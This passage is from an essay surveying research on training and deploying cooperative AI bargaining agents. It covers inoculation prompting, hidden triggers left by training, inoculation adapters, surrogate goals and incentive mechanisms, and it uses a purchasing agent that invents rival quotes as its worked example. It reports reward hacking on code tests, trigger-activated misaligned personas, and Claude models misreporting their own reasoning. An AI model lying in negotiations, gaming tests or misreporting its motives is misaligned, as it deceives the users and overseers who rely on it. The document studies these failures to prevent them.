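In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) first fine-tuned GPT-4.1 to answer mathematics problems in Spanish and in capital letters. When every training prompt included "You always speak in Spanish," the resulting model answered other questions in English, though still often in capitals. In later experiments, telling the model during training that it was a malicious, evil assistant greatly reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code and from the *School of Reward Hacks* data. Tan and colleagues suggest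 that the instruction makes the bad examples less surprising to the model, so training changes its general behaviour less.

Suppose the purchasing agent's firm fine-tunes it on 1,000 past deals that saved money. In all of them, the agent asks about volume discounts and compares delivery terms, which the firm wants it to learn. In 950 of them, it also falsely claims that a rival has quoted a lower price. The agent invents a quote in 2% of negotiations before this fine-tuning, but a model that fits the data will do so in 95%.

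In log-odds, $\ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$, training has to move the agent from −3.89 to 2.94, a change of 6.84. If training uses the ordinary prompts, the agent becomes a liar. Suppose instead that the developer adds "You invent rival quotes to get lower prices" to every training prompt, and that the agent already complies 80% of the time. The agent then starts at 1.39, so training has to add only 1.56 to reach 2.94. Even if all of that change carries over when the developer removes the sentence, the agent ends at −3.89 + 1.56 = −2.33, or about a 9% probability of lying.

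| Training prompt | False quotes under that prompt, before → after | False quotes under the ordinary prompt, afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% → 95% | 95% |
| Asks for false quotes, and the agent usually complies | 80% → 95% | 9% |
| Asks for false quotes, and the agent usually refuses | 10% → 95% | 78% |

The agent can still learn about volume discounts and delivery terms, because the added sentence doesn't mention them. The last row shows that the wording matters, because a request that the model mostly refuses accounts for little of the data, so the model has to learn the rest as a general habit.

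Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, a separate paper with the same main title, found this pattern in four settings. The more strongly a prompt brought out the unwanted behaviour before training, the better it usually worked as an inoculation, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90. In one setting, they trained a small Qwen model entirely on code written to pass one visible test and fail on other inputs. With two of the four inoculation prompts, the model wrote correct programs more often than before training. But small changes in wording could weaken the method. In an experiment on flattery, a prompt beginning "Behave as if" worked, but an otherwise identical one beginning "Respond as if" worked much less well.

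The prompt also has to describe the right fault. After Tan and colleagues inoculated models against malice in general, the models were no longer broadly misaligned but still wrote insecure code. An agent inoculated only against malice might likewise go on inventing quotes. If the prompt described a negotiator who refuses every concession, training might also suppress the firmness the agent needs with a supplier that keeps delivering less than ordered. Wichers and colleagues similarly found that inoculating a model against playfulness kept it from learning empathy.

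### Triggers left behind

A model trained to behave badly only on request has still learned the bad behaviour, and prompts that merely resemble the request may trigger it. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 on data that taught it to identify as Hitler when a question came with a particular formatting instruction, and it did so in 31% of tests. When they repeated the training with an inoculation prompt, "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character," as the system prompt, most of the resulting models claimed to be Hitler in at most 1% of answers without a system prompt. With the inoculation prompt restored, the rate was nearly 100%. The system prompt "Never adopt any unexpected characters" also brought the behaviour back in a substantial share of answers.

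A cautious operator might well write "Never invent rival quotes" in the purchasing agent's instructions, and this result suggests that the sentence could prompt the agent to invent them. A supplier's message with similar wording might accidentally have the same effect.

The training data affects how often a model later gives misaligned answers. In another experiment, GPT-4.1 learned to give obviously wrong answers to trivia questions under a prompt that asked for them. When it had trained on another model's answers, it gave misaligned answers to 21.6% of unrelated questions with that prompt restored. When it had trained on its own answers, the rate was 11.6%, and similar or opposite prompts had no effect. Written reasoning in the training data also helped DeepSeek-V3.1, which gave misaligned answers 3.1% of the time, compared with 18.4% in an earlier run without reasoning.

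Real reinforcement learning usually has both of these features, which may explain why inoculation has worked well there. According to Dubiński and colleagues, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it cut emergent misalignment by 75% to 90% in Anthropic's production training. That measurement did not use the inoculation prompt as a trigger. Riché and colleagues point out that inoculation also carries a risk in reinforcement learning that it doesn't have with fixed examples, because the model generates its own training data. An agent told to invent quotes will try more false quotes, and training will reinforce the profitable ones. A related method, recontextualisation, avoids this by collecting answers under a prompt that discourages the behaviour, then training on them as though the prompt had allowed it.

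### Leaving the honest deals uninoculated

If every example contains the inoculation prompt, training doesn't show the model how to behave without it. *Don't Inoculate Everything* (Dymkiewicz, Farrelly and colleagues, September 2026) introduced stratified inoculation prompting, which addresses this with a small set of clean examples. The firm's 50 honest deals would work as that set. Repeated five times each, they fill 250 of the 1,000 training places, and deceptive deals fill the other 750. The deceptive deals keep the request for false quotes. The honest ones are paired with ordinary instructions, irrelevant statements, calls for honest bargaining, and an explicit order not to follow the inoculation prompt, so the agent practises honesty even under an instruction that might otherwise trigger a lie.

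Dymkiewicz and colleagues tested six combinations of traits and models. In the one closest to the purchasing agent, an OLMo model with 32 billion parameters learned to use technical vocabulary from examples, most of which also gave reckless financial advice. The inoculation prompt was "You give reckless financial advice." The first two columns of figures are scores out of 100.

| Training | Technical vocabulary (wanted) | Harmful financial advice | Harmful answers to unrelated questions |
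|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.9 | 8.0 | 3.3% |
| Ordinary, 5% clean examples | 89.6 | 89.9 | 76.0% |
| Every example inoculated | 87.9 | 76.7 | 28.5% |
| Stratified | 80.1 | 17.4 | 12.6% |
| Ordinary, all examples clean | 83.1 | 4.8 | 17.4% |

Uniform inoculation was far less effective at stopping the bad advice here than in the arithmetic for the purchasing agent. Stratified inoculation removed most of the bad advice but also reduced the wanted vocabulary somewhat. In the other five experiments, stratified inoculation kept at least as much of the wanted trait as uniform inoculation did. The last column is less reliable because it counts only coherent answers, and fewer than 40% of answers were coherent after stratified training.

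Triggers weakened but did not disappear. Under prompts that did not ask for reckless advice, including some that forbade it, the harmful-advice score averaged 28.6, compared with 79.1 after uniform inoculation and 3.9 after training on clean data alone. The researchers did not search systematically for prompts that would break the method.

A firm with 50 honest deals could also discard the other 950. Dymkiewicz and colleagues tried this, repeating the clean examples until the model had trained for as long as in the stratified version. On a scale from no training effect to full effect, averaged over the six experiments, the model kept 91% of the wanted trait and 5% of the unwanted one under varied prompts. With the stratified method, it kept 97% and 12%. Discarding the bad data was safer but taught slightly less, and in the financial experiment it also produced many garbled answers. It may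 be the better choice for a firm that cares more about honesty than about a little extra profit.

Mislabelling deceptive deals as honest greatly increased leakage, while the reverse error had little effect. When sorting deals, the firm should therefore treat doubtful ones as deceptive.

### Inoculation adapters

Some models refuse to lie even when the prompt asks them to, which makes a prompt a poor inoculation. Riché and colleagues get round this by putting the unwanted trait into a removable set of weights, in three steps:

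1. Train a LoRA adapter on examples of the unwanted trait alone. For the purchasing agent, these could be false claims in unrelated conversations.
2. Freeze that adapter, attach it to the model, and train a second adapter on the profitable deals. The first one already accounts for the lies, so the second has less reason to learn them.
3. Discard the first adapter and use only the second.

The examples in the first step do not have to resemble the later task. In six experiments, adapters trained on other kinds of text worked about as well as those trained on matching text. A frozen adapter with random weights did nothing useful, so the benefit comes from the trait that the trained adapters contain.

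The method suppressed hate speech that a safety-trained model would not produce on request, which inoculation prompting failed to do. It also left fewer triggers. In three experiments where inoculation prompts had created triggers, the researchers found none with the basic version of the adapter, and an automated search for harmful prompts also found none. This makes sense because the adapter that the bad behaviour could depend on has been removed.

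However, the basic version kept less of the wanted trait than inoculation prompting. Two variants that learn when to weaken the frozen adapter kept more, but they suppressed the unwanted trait less and left more triggers. On average over nine experiments, the three versions offered better trade-offs than the older methods, but the margins of error were too wide to tell how much better. For a purchasing agent, the wanted trait might include knowing when to withhold payment, so a developer would have to test that separately.

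### Do models learn habits or characters?

One possible explanation for why training on false quotes would affect more than quotes is that a model learns a persona, a bundle of correlated traits. On this view, an invented quote is evidence about the assistant's character, and the model learns the rest of that character along with the lying. The Center on Long-Term Risk has a research programme built on this idea, which studies how personas that include spite, sadism or punitiveness arise.

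The persona account explains why the security class mattered in the insecure-code experiment. A teacher's helper and a saboteur can write the same faulty code, but they are different characters. It also explains why fine-tuning on harmless examples of unpopular tastes in art and music still made GPT-4.1 give misaligned answers 15.9% of the time in one experiment. The account would give developers a reason to care about a model's motives as well as its behaviour. Riché and other researchers argue that a reward largely determines what a model does but leaves open why. For example, a selfish tit-for-tat player and one that values fair dealing could earn identical rewards in training.

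The main reason to doubt that a model's character predicts its behaviour in new settings is that trivial cues can give the same model very different characters. Dubiński and colleagues found models that behaved well on every standard question but were broadly misaligned when asked to answer as a Python string. They call these conditional personas. If a formatting instruction can switch the character, knowing the character doesn't tell a developer how the agent will behave in the next setting. The traits may not go together as expected either. Affonso found that models that cooperated more in social dilemmas did not demand less when bargaining.

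A developer could test the account by training an agent on false quotes and then measuring its contributions to a public good, its treatment of an honest supplier and its willingness to warn a teammate. If the agent had acquired a dishonest character, all three should get worse, both in ordinary conversation and in purchase orders. If they got worse only in purchase orders, the developer would have to repeat the tests in every format the agent will encounter.

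## How hard the changes are to implement

Most of the changes described so far are out of reach for the firm that uses the purchasing agent. If it rents the model from an AI company, it can rewrite the prompt and perhaps fine-tune the model through a paid service, but it can't refit the reward model. The AI company can do all of this, at a cost, and it may break something else in the process. A change can be difficult in at least six ways, and a developer can check each one separately:

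- Access: does the change need only a prompt, a fine-tuning service, or the model's weights and the whole training system?
- Data: does anybody have examples of the right behaviour, or a cheap way to make them?
- Computing: how much does the change cost during training, and again each time the agent acts?
- Stability: how often does the training fail, or give a different result when repeated?
- Side effects: what else does the agent now do differently?
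- Proof: can an outsider tell that somebody really made the change?

Surrogate goals, a proposal for making threats less harmful, raise all six problems, and researchers have measured several of them.

### Redirecting a threat

Suppose Alice tells Bob's AI agent that she will spend 100 dollars on hostile advertising about Bob's business unless Bob leaves the local market. If the agent refuses and Alice keeps her word, she is 100 dollars poorer and Bob's business suffers. Bob could prepare for this by making his agent care as much about Alice burning 100 dollars of her own money as about her spending it on the advertising. Alice can then threaten to burn the money instead, with the same chance of getting what she wants. If the agent refuses and she burns it, Bob loses nothing.

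Caspar Oesterheld proposed surrogate goals in unpublished work in 2016, and Tobias Baumann named the idea in a blog post in 2017, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Surrogate goals and safe Pareto improvements*. A safe Pareto improvement is the more general idea of changing how agents bargain so that everyone ends up at least as well off, however they would have bargained originally. In *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing*, for example, two sides instruct their representatives not to raise armies, and to dislike an unarmed clash as much as they would have disliked a war.

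In an invented example, leaving the market would cost Bob 600 dollars and the advertisements would cost him 1,000. Alice gains 500 if he leaves, and she always carries out her threats. Bob's agent gives in 70% of the time.

| | Bob's expected loss | Alice's expected gain |
|---|---|---|
| Alice threatens to advertise | 0.7 × 600 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 720 | 0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 100 = 320 |
| Alice threatens to burn money | 0.7 × 600 = 420 | 0.7 × 500 − 0.3 × 100 = 320 |

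Bob saves 300 dollars and Alice loses nothing, so she has no reason to resist the arrangement. This is an advantage over a policy of refusing every threat. But extortion is as profitable as before, and surrogate goals only limit the damage when a threat fails.

The agent also has to treat the two threats almost identically. If it gives in to money-burning only 60% of the time, Alice's expected gain falls to 260 dollars, and she will go back to advertising. Even if the agent treats both threats the same, she has no reason to switch. Bob could give her one by making his agent slightly less likely to give in to the advertising threat, but this would backfire if Alice never noticed the surrogate goal. He could also have the agent treat burning 90 dollars like 100 dollars of advertising, so Alice would gain 3 dollars by switching.

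Baumann's original post, *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, recommends choosing a surrogate goal that is independent of what the person already cares about. Preventing murder would be a bad choice, because a single death threat would target both the surrogate and the original goal. Burning banknotes avoids this problem, but Alice could still threaten to burn money and advertise as well.

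### Four methods and 101 threats

Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues ran the first experiments on surrogate goals with language models, in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents* (April 2026). They had GPT-4 write 101 scenarios, which they filtered and corrected by hand. In one, a fraudulent company threatens to spread damaging rumours about a restaurant unless the owner buys a listing in its directory. Each scenario also has a version in which the threat is to burn the same amount of money, and another with a pointless threat, such as spending the money on pineapple pizzas.

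They compared four methods:

1. A prompt explains surrogate goals and tells the model to adopt one.
2. Fine-tuning trains the model to respond to money-burning threats as it already responds to ordinary ones.
3. A three-step program, or scaffold, calls the model in separate conversations. The first call checks for a money-burning threat. If there is one, the second rewrites it as the ordinary threat it replaces. The last call decides whether to give in.
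4. The same scaffold uses a model fine-tuned to do the rewriting.

The separate conversations matter because a model has a good reason to refuse if its context shows that nobody will be hurt. The model that makes the decision in the scaffold receives only a threat about rumours or advertisements. If the first two steps work perfectly, its response has to match its ordinary behaviour.

Before testing, Oesterheld and colleagues had to give the models ordinary behaviour worth copying. Some models seemed inclined never to give in to threats, which would have made the task trivial. Even strong models often gave in to pointless threats as readily as to real ones. The researchers therefore wrote long, careful instructions about which threats deserve a concession, so the results describe models that had this guidance.

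To measure success, they sampled 20 responses to each threat and compared the probability of giving in to the surrogate threat, after the change, with the probability of giving in to the ordinary threat before it. Sampling alone creates apparent differences. If a model gives in to both threats exactly 25% of the time, the squared difference between two samples of 20 averages 0.019, which looks like a gap of 14 percentage points. The researchers subtracted the part they expected from chance:

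$$\widehat{\Delta^2} = (\bar X - \bar Y)^2 - \frac{s_X^2}{n} - \frac{s_Y^2}{n},$$

where $\bar X$ and $\bar Y$ are the shares of responses that gave in, $s_X^2$ and $s_Y^2$ are the sample variances, and $n$ is the number of responses. The estimate can come out negative when the true gap is close to zero.

Fine-tuning matched the ordinary responses best, the three-step scaffold came a close second, and the simple prompt did much worse. The scaffold with the fine-tuned rewriter also beat the prompt.

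The order was different for side effects. An agent that dislikes burning money in threats might start to dislike it everywhere and, for example, waste its owner's time campaigning against an artist who burns banknotes. The researchers tested for this with 1,216 scenarios in which money might burn but nobody was making a threat. The last column of the table shows roughly how much the models' choices changed there.

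| Method | Match with ordinary threats | Change when there was no threat |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt, no written reasoning | Much worse | Over 10% |
| Prompt, with written reasoning | Much worse | Just over 5% |
| Fine-tuning | Best | About 9% |
| Three-step scaffold | Close second | 1% to 5% |

The scaffold does well here because it changes the agent's behaviour only when its first step detects a surrogate threat. The scaffold and fine-tuning had little or no effect on scores in general tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming. Claude 3 Opus scored much worse with the simple prompt, apparently because it refused more questions, while GPT-4's scores stayed about the same. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that the three-step scaffold is the best method overall.

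That conclusion seems right for a firm that cannot train its own model, but the comparison with fine-tuning was uneven. The only fine-tuned model was GPT-3.5, trained through OpenAI's public service in April 2024. The scaffold also ran on stronger models, and when it ran on GPT-3.5, refusals at the rewriting step were so frequent that only 55 of the 101 scenarios produced usable results. A current model would probably make fewer mistakes with any of the four methods, but it is unclear whether fine-tuning would still have larger side effects than the scaffold.

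The scaffold also needs more computation, because every message takes two calls to the model and every surrogate threat takes three. It is harder to build when the agent can do more than give in or refuse. For instance, Bob might respond to hostile advertisements with a campaign of his own, but it isn't clear what the equivalent response to a pile of burning banknotes would be.

### Why written reasoning complicates fine-tuning

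In principle, the fine-tuning is simple. The developer measures the original model's probability of giving in to the ordinary threat $x_d$, then trains the model until its probability of giving in to the surrogate threat $x_s$ is the same. If the model answers with a single word, the developer can read these probabilities directly from its output.

A model that reasons before deciding has no such number to read. Its probability of giving in is a sum over every piece of reasoning $z$ it might write:

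$$P(\text{give in} \mid x) = \sum_z P(z \mid x)\, P(\text{give in} \mid x, z).$$

Even with only two plausible choices at each of 100 words, there would be about $10^{30}$ pieces of reasoning to add up. Training would also require calculating how the sum changes with each of the model's weights. A more practical obstacle was that OpenAI's service accepted only examples of finished answers, not target probabilities.

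Oesterheld and colleagues therefore trained on samples of the model's reasoning and decisions. They recorded its responses to ordinary threats, then used the same text as the correct answers to the matching surrogate threats. These answers read oddly, because a threat to burn money gets a reply about rumours or advertisements. The method worked surprisingly well, perhaps because the matched threats are so similar.

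The obvious improvement is to use better reasoning from a stronger model, but that model may give in at a different rate. If the original model gives in twice in ten tries and the stronger one five times, the developer has to match the original rate by sampling more answers and discarding the surplus ones that give in. The researchers did this with GPT-4's answers, and GPT-3.5 learned less well from them than from its own.

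Sixty-nine scenarios were enough for training, and the other 32 were kept for testing. The model also trained on ordinary threats, to keep its responses to them the same, and on pointless threats, to make it refuse them. More than one pass through the data led to overfitting. Training on bare yes-or-no answers worked poorly, partly because the service returned invalid results. A developer with full access to a model would avoid some of these problems but would still have to deal with the sum over reasoning.

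This difficulty also affects changes that don't involve threats. Training an agent to forgive one defection in three means training it to forgive with a set probability, which is hard because a reasoning model reasons differently each time it makes a decision.

### Getting Alice to believe it

None of the 101 scenarios included a live threatener, so the experiments do not address the last of the six problems. Even if Bob's agent treats the two threats identically, Alice will switch only if she believes it does.

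Alice can't simply ask the agent how it responds to threats. In research summarised by the Center on Long-Term Risk, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues found that Claude models claimed to give unbiased answers on an estimation task while their values were influencing the estimates. Alice could test the agent with dozens of threats if Bob allowed it, but he could replace the agent the next day. He could also show her the scaffold's prompts, which are easier to read than a model's weights, but she would still need assurance that the agent she was dealing with used them.

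Private information makes surrogate goals harder to implement. In *Challenges to implementing surrogate goals*, Baumann points out that the two sides usually don't know exactly how attractive each threat is. Bob may not know what the advertisements would cost Alice, so he can't be sure how much burned money to treat as equivalent.

A surrogate goal also changes Bob's incentives, because he now loses nothing by refusing a threat. Suppose he replaces his agent with one that gives in to only 20% of threats of either kind. If Alice threatens to burn money, Bob's expected loss falls to 120 dollars and her gain to 20. Alice would do better to announce in advance that she ignores surrogate goals. If she threatened him with real advertisements, the new agent would cost Bob 920 dollars, so he would have reason to keep the old one. Both would then get the same outcome as before he adopted the surrogate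 goal.

In an April 2026 agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk discusses two conditions that might prevent this. Under the first, an agent makes the same demands whether or not the other side takes part in the arrangement. Under the second, it makes the demands it would have made had it known beforehand that the other side would not take part. Bob's new agent meets the first condition because it is equally stubborn with everybody, but it fails the second because Bob would never have chosen it without expecting Alice to burn money instead. The Center considers it an open question whether the second condition is necessary. If it is, developers may have to install surrogate goals before making any other decisions about how their agents bargain, which would be much harder to arrange than a scaffold.

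A sensible safety policy could also get in the way. A developer might forbid its AI to change its own values without human approval. In the agenda's example, a war leaves no humans to ask, so the AI could never adopt a surrogate goal. The proposed remedy is a narrow exception, but a safety team would find it hard to accept one that lets an AI change its values when nobody is available to object. The problem hardly arises for an ordinary purchasing agent, since the firm can install the goal itself.

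### Leaving the model alone and changing its incentives

If a change to the model is hard to prove, it may be easier to change the situation so that cooperating is in even a selfish agent's interest. Tewolde and colleagues compared several ways of doing this in the four games of *CoopEval*, where every agent had selfish goals. The six models were Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, a small Qwen model, and Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning.

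Their prisoner's dilemma pays 2 points each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection. A lone defector gets 3 and its partner gets 0. The mechanisms change this game in different ways:

- With repetition, the same players meet again with a probability of 80% after each round and see the last three rounds.
- With reputation, partners change every round, but each player can see what its new partner did before. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
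- With mediation, players can let a third party choose for them under published rules. It might cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect if only one does. Delegating is then never worse than choosing for oneself.
- With contracts, players agree on payments that depend on their moves. If a lone defector must pay its partner 2 points, it ends up with 1 instead of 3, and cooperating is the better move whatever the partner does.

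For mediation and contracts, the agents wrote the proposals themselves and voted on them. The table gives average payoffs on a scale where 0 means everyone defects and 1 means everyone cooperates. The last column shows the results after simulated selection, in which users gradually switched to the models that earned more.

| Mechanism | All six models equally common | After selection |
|---|---|---|
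| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Reputation, fuller version | 0.23 | Not calculated |
| Reputation, partner's own record | 0.32 | Not calculated |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The spread is surprising because, in theory, each of these mechanisms can sustain full cooperation among rational players. The weak results for reputation are a concern for open markets, where a purchasing agent often deals with a supplier for the first time. Agents cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no record. More information about the past also reduced cooperation, much as longer histories did in the studies of the memory curse.

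Tewolde and colleagues argue that training or prompting models to be prosocial may not withstand real incentives. Users and AI companies have to choose to do it, training for reasoning seems to make models less prosocial, and users may switch to whichever agent earns the most. Selection favoured cooperation when there was repetition, mediation or contracts, but drove out the more cooperative agents when there was no such mechanism. The agents mostly explained their choices by their own payoffs, so cooperation did not depend on trusting their motives.

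The argument is plausible, but the experiment doesn't test it directly, because none of the six models had special training to cooperate. The main cooperator that selection removed was GPT-4o, which cooperated about half the time in most of the games without a mechanism. GPT-4o also played poorly. It sometimes worked out which move was best and then chose at random to stay unpredictable, and it earned the least of the six with repetition, mediation and contracts too. An agent that cooperates only with cooperators might have survived much longer.

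Many encounters also lack an enforceable mechanism. A contract between the purchasing agent and a foreign supplier is worth little if no court or escrow service will collect the payment. A mediator has to control both agents' moves, and a reputation system needs someone to decide who was at fault in a dispute. Tewolde and colleagues accept that the options depend on the setting and that some benefits can't be transferred as payments. They also note that universal defection remains an equilibrium under all the mechanisms, so whether the agents cooperate still depends partly on their dispositions. Mechanisms and training work best together. Contracts can cover the large orders, and the agent's training has to cover whatever the contracts leave out.

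One mechanism that needs no court is telling agents how similar they are to their partner before they play. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a single prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an agent thinks that its partner will match a change of plan with probability $b$. If both were going to cooperate, switching to defection earns the agent $b \times 1 + (1-b) \times 3$ on average, which is less than the 2 it gets from mutual cooperation when $b$ is above one half. This reasoning treats the agent's own choice as evidence about its partner's, which many decision theorists reject. Six of the nine models nevertheless never cooperated at 0% similarity and always cooperated above a threshold somewhere between 60% and 80%.

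Similarity scores based on the models' answers to moral or personality questions recovered about 72% of the possible gain from cooperation, slightly more than mediation did. Scores based on a hard knowledge exam recovered almost none, because the models' answers differed too much. When the models judged the similarity themselves, they recovered between 40% and 80%.

But when Kundu and colleagues told five models that the similarity score came from random coin tosses or die rolls, only DeepSeek and Gemma treated it as noise. Unless similarity has to be proven, a dishonest supplier could therefore exploit a buyer's agent by announcing that its own agent is 95% similar and then defecting.

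### Whether the developer gains or loses

A developer that trains its agent to cooperate pays for the training, but much of the benefit goes to other companies' users. Whether the developer gains anything depends largely on whether its agent cooperates conditionally.

The average scores given earlier for the coin-dividing game Trust-and-Split allow a rough calculation. If a share $q$ of the partners in a market are agents trained with Advantage Alignment and the rest are defectors, choosing such an agent pays when

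$$41.6q + 26.2(1-q) > 30.0q + 27.5(1-q),$$

which holds once $q$ is above about 10%. By the same calculation, agents trained on the sum of both payoffs, which cooperate with everyone, do worse than defectors in any mixture. One simulated game can't settle what happens in real markets, but it suggests that a developer can afford conditional cooperation much more easily than unconditional kindness.

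The 10% threshold is hard to reach for a small company whose agents rarely meet each other. A large company might pass it on the first day, because its agents would often be on both sides of a deal. Concentration in the AI industry could therefore make cooperative training profitable, but it would also help agents collude against customers.

Even with good mechanisms, an agent can be too generous for its owner's benefit. Under the contracts in *CoopEval*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 earned 0.56 on average, while Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning earned 1.14, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes overly nice. A customer who saw those figures would probably choose Gemini, but the participants in Anthropic's office market didn't notice when their agent got them worse prices. Customers who can't see the difference won't punish a developer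 whose agent is generous or reward one whose agent is fair.

*AI Mediators* (2026) treats the design of an agent as itself a strategic move, and argues that some form of mediation should steer developers' choices towards fairness, efficiency and stability. Developers could face a social dilemma in which each prefers a market of cooperative agents but hesitates to go first. Industry standards or regulation could help, but only if someone can check whether an agent meets them.

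Proof is therefore the most valuable thing a developer could add, and it has the least evidence behind it. The table below rates the difficulty of each family of methods. M means the rating rests on what researchers measured or had to do in an experiment, and J means it is a judgement. For example, the stability rating for Advantage Alignment is marked M because two of eight runs failed, and the computing rating for hardened reward models is marked M because the method took three times as many GPU hours. The data rating in the first row is marked M because the seed agents relied on 10,000 simulated games, and the side-effects rating for inoculation is marked M because the method can leave triggers behind. The ratings for contracts and mediators assume that somebody has already built an institution to enforce them, which may be the hardest part.

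| Method | Access | Data | Computing | Stability | Side effects | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative examples and principles | Medium (M) | Medium (M) | Low (J) | Medium (J) | Medium (J) | High (J) |
| Rewards for whole interactions | High (M) | Medium (J) | High (J) | High (M) | Medium (J) | High (J) |
| Hardened reward models | High (M) | Low (M) | Medium (M) | Low (M) | Medium (J) | High (J) |
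| Inoculation in later training | Medium (M) | Low (M) | Low (J) | Medium (M) | Medium (M) | High (J) |
| Surrogate goal, fine-tuned | Medium (M) | Low (M) | Low (J) | Medium (M) | Medium (M) | High (J) |
| Surrogate goal, three-step scaffold | Low (M) | Low (M) | Medium (M) | Low (J) | Low (M) | High (J) |
| Contracts and mediators | Low (M) | Low (M) | Low (J) | Medium (M) | Medium (J) | Low (J) |
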